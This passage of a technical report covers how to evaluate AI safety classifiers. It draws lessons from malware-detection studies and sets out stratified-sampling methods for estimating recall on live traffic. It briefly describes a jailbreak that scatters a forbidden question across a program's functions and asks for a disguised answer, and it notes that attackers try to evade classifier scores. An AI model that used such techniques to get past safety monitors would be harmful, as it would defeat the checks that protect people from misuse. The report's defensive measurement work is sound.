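Phishing might be an unusually bad case. Malware detection research offers a comparison, and some of its experiments separate the causes of the gap between lab and real-world performance more clearly than the phishing studies do.

Arp and colleagues isolated the effect of sampling bias on detectors of malicious Android apps. They built two datasets, each combining 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones, for a base rate of 9%. The malicious apps came from Chinese app stores in the first dataset and from Google Play in the second. They trained and tested two classifiers on each dataset. When every app came from Google Play, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for a classifier called Drebin, and from 88.3% to 73.4% for the other. Drebin's accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the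 loss. With the mixed sources, one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, which shows that the classifier had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

Researchers can create such a mixture without noticing. About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo, a large public collection, come from Google Play, but about 70% of those that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese stores.

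*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined time and base rates together, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It compared ordinary cross-validation, which ignores the age of the apps, with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years. The table gives F1 scores for two published classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid.

| Share of malware in training and test data | Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
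|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Cross-validation | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 90% | Later apps | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10% | Cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% | Later apps | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The 10% rows are the realistic ones, since estimates of the share of malware among Android apps range from 6% to about 19%. In those rows, Drebin's F1 fell by more than a third as it aged. The base rate was the same in both tests, so it can't explain the drop. At 90% malware, the same ageing barely changes F1. A rule that flagged every app would have an F1 of 0.95 at that base rate, so Drebin's 0.94 is no better than having no classifier. An AI benchmark in which nine in ten prompts are harmful could hide ageing in the same way.

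Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test. All training data should be older than the test data, the share of malware in the test should match the best estimate for real use, and the harmless and malicious apps should come from the same period. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, a classifier can tell them apart by the version of Android they use. Similarly, if a prompt collection paired harmless conversations from 2023 with jailbreaks from 2026, a classifier could separate them by signs of their age instead of by whether they are harmful.

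A later paper, also titled *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), extended this work to 259,230 Android apps over five years. Drebin's F1 was 0.85 in cross-validation but averaged 0.50 over the four years after training. Classifiers for other kinds of malware declined less. One for Windows programs averaged 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files averaged 0.97, though over only ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, so the malware written for them does too. AI safety classifiers are probably more like the Android case, because developers replace language models often and attackers share new jailbreaks quickly. But this is a guess based on similarity, and the PDF result shows that classifiers don't always lose much performance over time.

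Retraining recovered much of the loss. Each month, Kan and colleagues labelled the 1% of new apps with the least certain scores and added them to the training data, which raised Drebin's average from 0.50 to 0.63. Labelling every new app raised it to 0.79.

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest parallel to moving from benchmark to deployment. The detectors in this study judge a program by what it does while running. Researchers normally train and test such detectors on recordings from a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious programs. In those tests, the detectors catch about 95% of malware at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. Kaya and colleagues tested them on recordings that a security company had made on its customers' computers. At the same FPR, detectors trained on sandbox recordings caught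 about 17% of the malware, and detectors trained on recordings from customers' computers caught about 49%.

These losses of recall were measured at a fixed FPR, so base rates did not cause them. One cause was that signatures and other quick methods deal with the easy programs first and leave the hard ones for the behavioural detector. Adjusting the sandbox test for this lowered recall from 95% to about 60%. Another cause was that some malware stops when it detects a sandbox, which leaves a very short recording. The detectors learned to treat short recordings as malicious, but that rule does not hold on customers' machines.

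The 49% is a reason to doubt that an AI provider can close the gap simply by training on its own traffic, since the equivalent step here recovered less than half of the loss. But the comparison is harsh because the company's other defences had missed all the malware in this test, so the whole chain must have caught a larger share than its last stage did. A similar effect is likely in AI cascades such as the one Kramár and colleagues tested, where the language model's error rate could be much higher on the uncertain prompts it receives than on a whole benchmark.

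Faulty tests are common across security research. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on topics from network intrusion to online scams and found at least partial sampling bias in 90% of them. In 73%, the classifier benefited from information that would not be available in practice, such as data from the future. They chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, but phishing researchers do not stand out as careless.

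Newer research on language models has similar problems. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that affected them. Many of these papers are about finding software flaws rather than safety classifiers, and a pitfall may not change a result much. In one experiment, though, adding 20% of the test data to the training data raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11. A guard model trained on public jailbreaks could gain a similar advantage on a benchmark that contains them.

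### Where AI benchmarks repeat the phishing faults

Harmful requests are rare in AI traffic, as phishing is among web pages, but they make up a much larger share of benchmarks. Drawing the examples from real use does not fix this. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) uses a moderation benchmark from a working safety system, yet 934 of the benchmark's 1,500 examples are risky. The benchmark's creators wanted to assess risks and did not intend the mix to reflect the natural rate. They also added adversarial versions of some risky examples, so even recall may differ between the benchmark and the original traffic.

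Datasets for AI classifiers, like those for phishing detectors, tend to take harmful and harmless examples from different places. Fomin's results fell by 8.4 percentage points on datasets left out of training, measured across the whole collection. Single-class datasets probably don't explain this drop, because it was larger, at 12.5 points, on datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes.

Attackers adapt in both fields, but evading detection may weaken their attacks more when the target is an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and tell the model to reassemble it and answer in a disguised format. Two attacks of this general kind also made the model less capable, lowering Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to 32% in one case and to 49% in the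 other. Cloaking does not weaken a phishing attack in this way, because the victim still sees a perfect copy of the bank's page. The defender's advantage may not last, however, because the two attacks reduced accuracy by such different amounts that Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that reduce it less.

### What an AI provider can do that phishing researchers could not

Most academic phishing researchers never saw the pages that people visited. An AI provider, by contrast, processes every prompt, so it can use a sample to choose its classifier's threshold. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. A provider that sets such weights decides in advance which mistakes it most wants to avoid, and it can then check on real traffic whether it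 has avoided false alarms on ordinary prompts.

Providers do not necessarily train on the traffic they have. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples, and Cunningham and colleagues list data closer to production traffic as a possible improvement. Traffic also provides many harmless examples but very few confirmed attacks.

A second check makes false alarms rarer and less harmful, because a mistaken flag from the first classifier only uses some computing time. The benefit depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate language-model classifier agreed less in their scores on jailbreak attempts than two language-model classifiers did, although all had learned from the same kind of data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage decides only whether a text is about a sensitive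 subject such as biology, and a later stage judges whether the text is harmful. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising bad intentions, so a topic filter should miss fewer attacks, but a disguised request could get past either kind of classifier.

These advantages mostly concern false alarms. A provider has good reason to expect fewer unexpected false alarms for ordinary users than the phishing record suggests, but much less reason to expect high recall.

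### Why missed attacks may be a bigger problem for AI

A bank can confirm whether a web page is its own, which settles most disputes about phishing. Whether a prompt is harmful, however, depends on a policy, and careful people can disagree even when they apply the same one. *FlexGuard* (2026) tests guard models under stricter and looser definitions of harm. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2% from the strict definition to the loose one. Some of this drop may occur because a looser policy leaves fewer harmful items, which lowers precision. An operator whose policy differs from the benchmark's could still see such a drop on the first day, before any users or attackers change their behaviour.

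Vague categories are the hardest to label accurately. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), an audit of the warning labels that the social network Bluesky attaches to posts, measured a precision of 94% for nudity labels but only 51% for rudeness labels. Requests for help with cyberattacks can be similarly vague, since a security professional and a criminal may ask the same question.

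Phishing researchers also have public feeds of reported attacks, which do not depend on the detector under test. The feeds are incomplete, but outsiders used them to discover how little Chrome's detector caught. AI misuse, by contrast, happens in private conversations, and the person who gets harmful help has no reason to report it. A provider may learn of a missed attack only if a researcher discloses the method or the harm becomes visible elsewhere.

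Long inputs are another difficulty for AI classifiers. A phishing detector usually judges one page, while a harmful request to an AI system may build up over a conversation or sit inside a large body of code. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, when instructed to look for attacks, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of very long ones. Some classifiers cannot process the whole input. In a comparable case, detecting software flaws, Evertz and colleagues found that about 49% of vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens, a common input limit. A guard model with that limit would never process an attack that began later in the text.

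Finally, average recall may be the wrong measure for the most serious misuse. The damage from ordinary phishing grows roughly with the number of victims, so blocking 99% of attacks prevents most of it. But when someone seeks help building a weapon, one success could matter more than thousands of blocked attempts. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and someone makes 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure, which raises the chance, and the provider can suspend an account that keeps triggering the classifier, which lowers it. A benchmark that tests each prompt separately doesn't measure either effect.

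### Three predictions and how certain they are

*Precision will fall when the base rate falls.* This is certain as long as the threshold, recall and FPR stay the same and the FPR is above zero, because it follows from the precision formula, which applies to any classifier. Pendlebury and colleagues showed the same effect in reverse when they removed harmless apps from their test set, which raised precision and left recall unchanged. However, the error rates may not stay the same. Phishpedia's FPR, for example, was far lower on a live stream than in the lab, which kept its precision high. A classifier will therefore have lower precision at a low base rate than on an evenly split sample of the same traffic, but its precision may still be high enough.

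*False alarms will differ in kind and number.* This is likely because benchmarks rarely contain the same harmless items as real traffic. There could be more or fewer false alarms in use than in testing, depending on whether the benchmark's harmless items are easier or harder than those in the traffic. The people affected will differ too, and chemists and security staff are likely to see more than their share. The difference may be small for a provider that sets its threshold on natural conversations, as it was for Anthropic, but it could be large in either direction for a company that runs a downloaded guard model at its default threshold.

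*Recall will be lower on real misuse.* This is plausible, but hardly anyone has measured it. The losses on unfamiliar datasets and newly written attacks support it, as does the fall that Kaya and colleagues found on customers' computers. The Bluesky audit gives a rare estimate of recall on live traffic, which was possible because the posts are public. In a random sample, the service had labelled only 22% of the posts the auditors considered harmful, although 84% of the labels it did apply were correct. This is weak evidence about AI misuse because Bluesky combines automated labels with human ones, the auditors may have counted posts that its rules allow, and no earlier test gives a recall figure for comparison.

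Recall could also be higher in deployment than on a benchmark of elaborate jailbreaks, if most people who misuse AI ask directly for what they want. But it could be high on average and still low for the few skilled attackers who can do the most harm.

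## How to test a safety classifier on deployment traffic

An operator with access to its own traffic can estimate recall on real misuse, which almost all published results lack. It runs the classifier on live traffic, labels a sample and uses the labels to estimate how much harm the classifier missed. Social media companies already measure harmful posts in a similar way. The task is harder for AI providers because harmful exchanges are so rare that an ordinary random sample will probably contain none.

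### Running the classifier in shadow

The test starts with a shadow deployment, like the month-long one Anthropic ran for its final CBRN system. The operator should store the score of every exchange, including unflagged ones, because the later steps depend on these scores.

A classifier that already blocks exchanges is harder to evaluate. When it blocks an answer, reviewers can't tell whether the main model would have refused anyway. Blocked users may also reword their requests or leave, which changes the traffic. Shadow deployment avoids both problems, but it lets through any harm that only the new classifier would have caught, so operators usually keep their existing safeguards running. If those safeguards stop the easy attacks first, the test will understate the new classifier's recall on all attacks. A shadow test also can't show how attackers will respond once blocking starts.

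### Choosing what to count

Recall, like the false alarm rate, depends on whether the operator counts exchanges, conversations or accounts. Suppose a conversation contains 20 harmful exchanges and the classifier flags one of them. Recall is 5% if the operator counts exchanges and 100% if it counts conversations. The second figure is more useful if one early flag is enough to end the conversation, but it is misleading if the flag comes after the user has received the harmful answer.

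*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles a similar choice. Pinterest measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one.

An AI provider may prefer to sample accounts first and then exchanges within each account. Otherwise, one automated customer sending a million nearly identical requests could fill much of a random sample and leave it with few independent cases. The provider's calculations need to account for both sampling steps. The examples below count exchanges.

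### Why recall costs more to measure than precision

Suppose a classifier screens 10 million exchanges a day and flags 5,000, of which 800 are harmful, so its precision is 16%. The operator can estimate this with little effort, since reviewing a random sample of 500 flags would typically give a figure between about 13% and 19%.

Recall also depends on how many of the 9,995,000 unflagged exchanges are harmful. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 of these at random and find no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of finding none in n exchanges is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Here it is 0.03%, or about 3,000 missed exchanges, which gives a lower limit for recall:

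recall = 800 / (800 + 3,000) = 21%

If reviewers label 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find no harm, the operator knows only that recall is probably between 21% and 100%. To raise the lower limit to 80%, reviewers would have to label about 150,000 unflagged exchanges without finding any harm.

Measuring the number of misses accurately takes even more work. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates that if one unflagged item in 1,000 is harmful, estimating that rate to within 20% of its value takes labels for about 96,000 randomly chosen items. If the classifier in the example missed 200 exchanges a day, the rate would be about one in 50,000, and estimating it with the same precision would take about 4.8 million labels.

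### Sampling by score

Unflagged exchanges with scores just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than those with scores near zero. The operator can use this by dividing the unflagged traffic into score bands and labelling a larger share of the higher bands, a method called stratified sampling. This is one way to spend the same 10,000 labels, with invented results:

| Score band | Unflagged exchanges | Labelled | Chance of selection | Harmful exchanges found | Estimated misses |
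|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 15,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 5 | 24 | 120 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Near zero | 9,900,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,995,000 | 10,000 | | 28 | 200 |

Each labelled exchange stands for itself and for the similar exchanges that nobody labelled, so the operator divides by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

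Here yᵢ is 1 if labelled exchange i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is its chance of selection. The 24 harmful exchanges in the top band count five times each and the four in the middle band count 20 times each, which gives an estimated 200 misses. Estimated recall is therefore 800 / (800 + 200), or 80%. If the lowest band contains no harmful exchanges, the 95% range is roughly 130 to 340 misses, which puts recall between about 70% and 86%. If there were 200 misses in the traffic, a simple random sample of the same size would include an average of only 0.2 misses.

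Tests of the method show gains of varying size. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 labels from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. Wei and colleagues needed up to half as many labels as with random sampling on a large set of news comments, and 15% to 42% fewer on six Reddit forums. At Pinterest, choosing posts by risk score as well as by views put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample.

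The score can come from any model. As Wei and colleagues explain, a poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The estimate is unbiased only if every exchange has some chance of being selected. Dobi and colleagues therefore add a small constant to each risk score and give unscored posts a typical score.

Favouring high-scoring posts too strongly when sampling can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling posts in proportion to the fourth power of their score gave a confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself, because the few low-scoring violations that still entered the sample carried very large weights in the estimate.

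### Harmful exchanges that score near zero

The range of 70% to 86% assumes that the lowest band contains no harmful exchanges, but the only evidence for this is that none turned up in 3,000 labels. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of that band, or 9,900 exchanges, could still be harmful. Recall could then be as low as 7%, which is below the 21% lower limit from the random sample, where about 9,900 of the 10,000 labels would have been taken from the lowest band. Stratified sampling narrows the range only if nearly all harmful exchanges score in the upper bands, and skilled attackers try to score as low as they can.

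The usual formula for dividing labels between bands makes the number of labels in a band proportional to N · √(p(1 − p)), where N is the size of the band and p is its share of harmful exchanges. Even if only ten of the 9.9 million exchanges in the lowest band were harmful, the formula would give that band about 72% of the labels. But the operator doesn't know p in advance, and a small pilot sample would almost certainly contain no harmful exchanges, in which case the formula would give the band no labels. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each band's pilot results.

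Combining 30 days of samples would also help, because the operator would then have 90,000 labels from the lowest band. If none of those labels were "harmful", the limit for that band would fall to 330 misses a day. Recall would then be at least about 60% if the other bands still contained 200 misses a day.

A second classifier of a different design could find exchanges that fool the first, and the operator could put these in their own band. Account investigations and outside reports may reveal other missed attacks, which are useful for training but can't go into the formula because nobody knows their chance of selection.

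### Wrong, disputed and late labels

Suppose reviewers mistakenly label one harmless exchange in 1,000 as harmful. They would make about three such mistakes in the lowest band, and each would count as 3,300 missed harmful exchanges. These 9,900 false misses would lower estimated recall from 80% to about 7%. An expert should therefore check every harmful label from the lower bands, which takes little time because there are so few.

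Pinterest has the same difficulty on a larger scale because a language model does most of its labelling. If 0.1% of views are harmful and the model has a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, about half of the views it labels harmful are false positives. Dobi and colleagues therefore focus on reducing the model's false positives. When errors become large enough to matter, they correct the measured share of harmful views with the earlier formula for estimating a base rate from a flag rate. The formula is just as sensitive here to a small error in the FPR. People check part of the same weighted sample to estimate the model's recall and FPR. A separate convenience sample could give the wrong error rates, because the model may make more mistakes on the content that people view most.

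Dobi and colleagues find that most of the labelling model's false positives are borderline cases, on which experts may disagree. When they do, an operator can report precision as a range instead of forcing an answer on each case. If experts disagree about 200 of the 800 flagged exchanges in the example, precision is between 12% and 16%.

Some labels change later, for instance when an investigation connects a harmless-looking question to a wider attack. Google waited ten days before collecting the labels for its later phishing test. An AI provider could label the same sample again after a fixed delay and report how much the estimate changed. It should also relabel old samples when its policy changes, or a new definition of harm could be mistaken for a change in the classifier's performance.

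### Comparing the traffic with a benchmark

The example has about 1,000 harmful exchanges in 10 million, a base rate of 0.01%. Suppose the classifier had 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate on an evenly split benchmark. The operator can use those rates and the new base rate to forecast precision, then compare the forecast with the precision measured on the traffic.

| Measure | Benchmark, even split | Benchmark corrected to a base rate of 0.01% | Traffic |
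|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| FPR | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.042% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 8.7% | 16% |

The base rate explains the fall in precision from 99.9% to 8.7%. The differences between the last two columns come from the exchanges themselves. Harmless traffic was easier to classify than the benchmark's harmless items, so precision was better than forecast. But the classifier missed 20% of the harmful exchanges instead of 5%, and an operator who looked only at precision would not notice the increase.

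Before launch, the operator usually doesn't know the base rate, but can make the same correction for several plausible rates to see whether the classifier would be usable at each.

### Setting the threshold

The stratified sample also shows what a lower threshold would do. If the classifier also flagged everything in the band just below the current threshold, it would catch about 120 more harmful exchanges a day, raising recall to 92%. It would also flag 14,880 more harmless exchanges a day, lowering precision to 4.6%. The change may be worthwhile if a second classifier checks each flag, but probably not if each flag blocks a user.

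The operator should choose the threshold on earlier traffic and measure the result on later traffic, as Google did when it split its phishing data by date. Otherwise the threshold may fit the quirks of one sample. Splitting by date can still leave related examples on both sides. Dalton and colleagues mention medical data, where records from one patient can end up in both the training and test sets. An AI provider has the same problem with accounts and with jailbreaks that many people copy. It can keep each account on one side of the split and remove near-copies from the test data, as Dalton and colleagues did with phishing pages. If copied attacks are common, however, the result without them no longer estimates recall on all traffic, so the operator may want to report recall with and without the copies.

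### Repeating the test

Pinterest has measured harmful content daily for more than a year. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% between one week and another.

The test in the worked example would be much less sensitive. A planning formula from Dobi and colleagues puts the smallest detectable weekly change at about 0.76 times the half-width of the daily confidence interval, divided by the estimate. With an estimate of 200 misses a day and an interval of 130 to 340, that is about 40%. The operator would probably notice an increase from 200 to 280 misses a day but could easily overlook an increase to 220. The smallest detectable change could be larger still, because this calculation ignores the lowest band and assumes that errors on different days are independent.

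The model that supplies the sampling scores can get worse without biasing the estimate. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, moderate deterioration widened the confidence intervals by 27% and severe deterioration widened them by 63%, with almost no bias in either case. A change in the labelling model is more dangerous because it can look like a change in harm. When the measured rate moves unexpectedly, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends those that most affect the estimate to experts.

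An AI provider should also repeat the test after it updates the classifier, the main model or the policy. Between tests, the provider can set statistical alarms on the classifier's scores and take an extra sample when one goes off.

### When nobody may read the traffic

All of this requires someone to read users' conversations. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists privacy among the main obstacles to monitoring. Activity logs can contain personal data, and a provider's promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing the logs. Some AI platforms offer configurations that keep no data. A sample therefore covers only the traffic that reviewers are allowed to read, and attackers may prefer to operate where reviewers can't see them.

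*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tries to estimate a guard model's errors without showing the text to a person. A second model, trained on public datasets that people have already labelled, receives the text and the guard's decision and predicts whether the decision is correct. The Microsoft researchers used 13 such datasets and left each out in turn to imitate unfamiliar traffic.

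They also tested a stricter setting in which no model may read the text either. Software first converts the text to a list of 3,072 numbers, keeps only the sign of each, and adds random noise. The second model receives only this fingerprint and the guard's decision. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether the guard's decision was right.

| Guard model | Always trusting the guard | Best model that reads the text | Model that receives only a fingerprint |
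|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 72% |

The best results came from GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its instructions. The fingerprints protected privacy but removed most of the useful information.

These results do not show how to measure recall on real traffic. Among the versions that gave probabilities, even the best was off by about 21 percentage points on average. The guards in the experiment were wrong on 31% to 42% of the test items, while the classifier in the worked example is wrong on 0.04% of exchanges. A second model would need to be extremely accurate to find 200 misses among 10 million exchanges without its own mistakes far outnumbering them.

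Faulkner and colleagues recommend the method for ranking decisions but advise against using it to estimate overall accuracy. With the best ranking for each guard, an operator could accept the most trusted 24% to 36% of decisions with an error rate of at most 10%, and send doubtful decisions to a stronger automated check. If a few authorised reviewers may read selected exchanges, the operator could also use the ranking as the score for a stratified sample.

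### What each kind of test is good for

The only attacks in deployment traffic are ones that people have already tried, so a sample from this month can't show whether the classifier will catch a jailbreak invented next month.

Some harm is also too rare to sample. If one person a week sends a serious request for help with a weapon, that request is one exchange among 70 million. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges a day would have a 0.1% chance of including it. Stratified sampling would improve the odds only if the request received a fairly high score, and then the classifier might have caught it anyway.

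Benchmarks and red-teaming remain necessary. A benchmark can contain hundreds of examples of a rare harm. Developers can run it before launch, repeat it after every update and compare several classifiers on the same items. Red-teamers can search for new attacks and adapt when one fails, whereas stored examples are fixed.

| Question | Most useful test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Did an update make the classifier worse on known attacks? | A fixed benchmark | Developers may fit the classifier to it over time |
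| Which of two classifiers is better on difficult cases? | A benchmark, with both set to the same low FPR | The order may differ on real traffic |
| Can a determined attacker get through? | Red-teaming | The result depends on the attackers' skill and time, and is not a recall figure |
| How often will the classifier interrupt harmless users? | Shadow deployment, with a labelled sample of flags | Harmless traffic may change after launch |
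| What share of actual misuse does it catch? | Shadow deployment, with a stratified sample of unflagged traffic | Harm that scores near zero, is very rare or is in traffic nobody may read |
| Has performance changed since the last test? | Repeated traffic samples, together with a fixed benchmark | Small changes need a great many labels |

### What laws and standards require

Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required online platforms to report on their automated moderation at least once a year, or every six months for the largest platforms. The reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Wei and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define accuracy or specify what data to measure it on. They built a simple keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of toxic comments, so a platform could report high accuracy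 for a filter that misses most toxic comments. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead.

British rules are more specific, but they concern tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse material. The regulator Ofcom can require online services to use these tools, and its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) gives illustrative questions for auditing them. Developers must report the FPR, and they get full marks only if their tests are large, diverse and representative. They should also show consistent performance over time in realistic tests and, "where relevant, when deployed". The questions also cover past accuracy, precision and recall, but don't require these figures to come from live traffic.

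The National Crime Agency wanted test datasets to have explicit ratios of harmless to illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Annex 7 summary of consultation responses*. Explicit ratios would make it easier to correct results for a realistic base rate. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns. The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* in September 2026.

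Rao and colleagues consider repeated testing after deployment necessary because controlled tests can't reproduce the conditions of real use. But NIST's report sets no requirements, and participants in its workshops said they lacked trusted standards for such monitoring and were often unsure what to measure.
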